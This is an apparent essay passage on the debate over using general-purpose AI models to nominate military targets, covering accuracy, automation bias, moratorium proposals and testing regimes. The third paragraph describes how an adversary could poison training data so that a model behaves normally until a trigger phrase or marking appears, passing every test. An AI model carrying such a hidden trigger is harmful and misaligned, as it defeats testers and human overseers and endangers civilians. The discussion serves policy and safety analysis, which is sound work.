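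In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue against using general-purpose models for targeting and conclude that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether. They argue that these models are inaccurate and that nobody can trace all the data and human labour that went into them. An enemy could plant harmful examples in public training data or exploit personal data that the model has absorbed. The data and labour behind a model built only for military use might be easier to trace, but the model would still make mistakes.

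In a later statement, Khlaaf says that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate. The best current models do much better than that on some tasks, but there is no public figure for their accuracy at nominating targets. She also argues that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias weakens the human check. She is nearly right if reviewers catch only one error in ten, but the two uses are very different if they catch 99 in 100.

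The security argument is harder to answer with test results. Someone who corrupts a model can make it behave normally until a particular phrase or marking appears in its input. The corrupted model could pass all six kinds of test because the testers wouldn't know which phrase or marking to include. Restricting what the model can do would limit the damage, but an army that can't establish where a model came from has good reason not to let it nominate targets.

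Some groups want a broader halt. Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states meet conditions that include meaningful human control at a pace people can handle. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. A halt would prevent errors that AI introduces or speeds up, but it could leave in place human mistakes that software might catch, such as an old target list or a contradictory record. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the net effect on civilians to depend largely on the quality of the system and of human oversight.

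Others think testing can make limited uses acceptable. CNAS recommends that developers involve operators early, that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, and that the Pentagon give testers shared, validated simulations. Porter and colleagues add that armed forces will keep buying these systems whether or not test methods are ready, so critics should offer solutions too. This is a good reason to develop tests, but it doesn't justify fielding a system before it has passed them.

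Many of the critics also want more testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that ordinary military safety procedures would easily have exposed the risks of general-purpose models in defence pilots. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. The main disagreement is about what armies may do before that evidence exists. An army could replay past cases, run shadow trials and hold exercises with planted errors even during a moratorium, because none of these tests requires anyone to act on a system's nominations.
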